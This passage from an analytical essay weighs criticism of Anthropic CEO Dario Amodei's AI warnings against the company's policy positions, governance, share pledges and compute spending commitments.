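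These critics had interests too. Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, and LeCun's employer was giving away open models. Amodei's defenders also have interests. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that he said had invested in it, according to Fortune (2025). If interests were enough to discredit a position, both sides would be discredited, so the dispute has to be judged on the content of the rules.

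The content of SB 53 favors Amodei, but other policies are less clear. He told Kamath that his position on chip exports was another stand that had hurt Anthropic, because it had angered the company's suppliers. But keeping advanced chips out of China also holds back Chinese AI companies, which compete with Anthropic. A company can also gain from weak rules as well as strict ones. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, California's stricter bill, before endorsing the "far weaker" SB 53. Lansing omits that Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 and, after getting some of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Still, the draft federal bill that leaked this October, which would have overridden stricter state laws, fits Lansing's suspicion better than Sacks's.

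### The rich man who says capitalism is bad

Kamath asked whether Amodei was like a rich person who says that capitalism is bad. If the rich really believed that, he said, they would stop accumulating wealth and nudge their friends to do the same. Amodei answered that he had never said AI was bad. He compared himself to a rich person who thinks capitalism does good but needs rules against pollution and inequality. He also compared himself to a driver steering around trees and potholes, who might occasionally have to slow down.

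That is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Amodei also does better on Kamath's test than one might expect, because the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the opening price, the average founder would still keep about $5 billion. The pledge reduces the founders' personal motive to exaggerate, but a conflict of interest remains because good causes also receive more when the share price rises.

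Amodei has power at stake as well as money. He told Kamath that he was "somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few AI companies had acquired, and pointed to a trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. It also reports that the seven founders get 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

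### "Much too weak"

Other critics accept that the danger is real but complain that Amodei doesn't act as if it is. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson responded to his September call for a slowdown with *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026). She argued that if Amodei truly agreed with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left the industry in protest, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially its work on AI that builds its own successors. D'Ancona is harsher and calls the company's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality".

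Olson's argument has a precedent in 1974, when leading biologists called a voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments because they feared the hazards. She also thinks Anthropic could afford to stop developing better models, since most businesses have yet to make good use of the ones they already have, and it could make money by helping them. Amodei would dispute this. He told Kamath that customers strongly prefer the most capable model and care much less about price. If so, a company that stopped improving its models would soon lose customers. The biologists, by contrast, had no customers to lose, and they resumed work the next year under agreed safety rules.

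Her argument counts against Amodei's judgment more than against his forecast. Someone can believe a technology is close and dangerous and still build it if he thinks others will build it anyway and do it worse. Anthropic gives this reason in its document on how Claude should behave, calling its position "a calculated bet" that safety-focused companies should be at the frontier "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

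### Who is making the wave

That "if" matters even more to the tsunami comparison. As Landymore objected, Anthropic is playing a major part in creating this wave, and Amodei's part began before the company existed. When Kamath remarked that OpenAI had believed in scaling laws too, Amodei replied, "Well, yeah — we succeeded," meaning that he and his colleagues had persuaded its leaders. The tsunami metaphor obscures this involvement, but his co-founder Jack Clark is more open about it. In the post that provoked Sacks, which 404 Media quotes, Clark compares AI to a mysterious creature and adds that "the creature is of our own creation".

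Amodei's part in building AI does not make its effects any smaller, and it may mean he knows more about how large they will be. But it does weaken his complaint about everyone else. He is one of the few people who can slow AI development, so it is odd for him to be disappointed that the public has not reacted.

Amodei can reply that Anthropic could not stop AI progress alone. OpenAI's best model is roughly level with Anthropic's, so if Anthropic closed tomorrow, others would still have models about as capable and would keep improving them. He is probably right, but "coming regardless" leaves open how soon. By his own account, Anthropic gave the world a few extra months in 2022, when it was a small company, by not releasing a model. If so, the much larger Anthropic of today must be able to speed up or slow down progress. The car he described to Kamath, with a driver who can brake, fits his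 position better than the tsunami he had described a few minutes earlier.

### Why not buy more compute?

Amodei asks people to judge him by his actions, and those include Anthropic's spending. In February, Patel pointed out that anyone who expects a country of geniuses within one to three years should want the largest data centers possible, because the geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars. Yet Amodei had been describing Anthropic as more careful with its spending than its rivals.

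Amodei said the two positions were consistent. He was fairly sure when the technology would arrive but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it, and ordering too much compute too early could bankrupt Anthropic.

Patel objected that if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei answered that beyond a certain point each extra dollar of compute brings a smaller gain, and that a rival who bought more might not survive long enough to benefit. This is sound as a point about finance. The geniuses' work brings in no money to pay the company's suppliers until somebody buys it, and a new drug takes years to reach patients.

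But Amodei then gave an example that undercuts his explanation. He asked what would happen if the geniuses arrived in the middle of 2028 instead of a year earlier, and answered, "You go bankrupt." The delay in this example is in the technology rather than its adoption. He had admitted to "a little uncertainty on the technical side", and a one-year delay was enough to ruin the company. His doubt therefore concerns both the technology and its adoption, and his reply holds only in part.

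This doesn't show that he disbelieves his forecast. He gave the short dates even odds, which is too uncertain to stake a company on. Even at 90%, he would be accepting a one-in-ten chance of ruin. In December 2025, he said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He would expect actual growth to exceed that scenario about nine times out of ten, so purchases based on it reflect his pessimistic case and are weak evidence of what he thinks most likely.

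Comparisons with bigger spenders don't help much either. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure with the $200 billion that Amazon intended to spend in 2026 alone. But Amazon can cover a mistake with money from its other businesses, and it can rent spare data centers to others.

Anthropic has since become much bolder in its spending. By November its purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute, had reached $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay for much of this capacity whether it uses it or not, while many of its customers can leave at short notice. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for developing future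 models and only $2.4 billion on serving customers. A company would be foolish to divide its money that way if it privately expected progress to stall.

Meeting the commitments would still take much less than a country of geniuses. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and the rest due this decade averages about $117 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so sales would have to grow by roughly 70% to cover the later compute bills, and by more to cover everything else. Sales of very good software for offices and programmers might grow that much.

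So far Amodei seems to have been too cautious in buying compute. Tenfold growth from $10 billion a year in January would have brought revenue to an annual rate of about $42 billion by mid-August, well below Anthropic's actual rate that quarter. The company also spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which turned a profit into an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It probably needed that compute because demand had outgrown the capacity it had ordered in advance. Amodei's purchases fit the even odds he gave Patel, but if he could see the wave as clearly as he told Kamath he could, he would have worried less about its arriving a year late.
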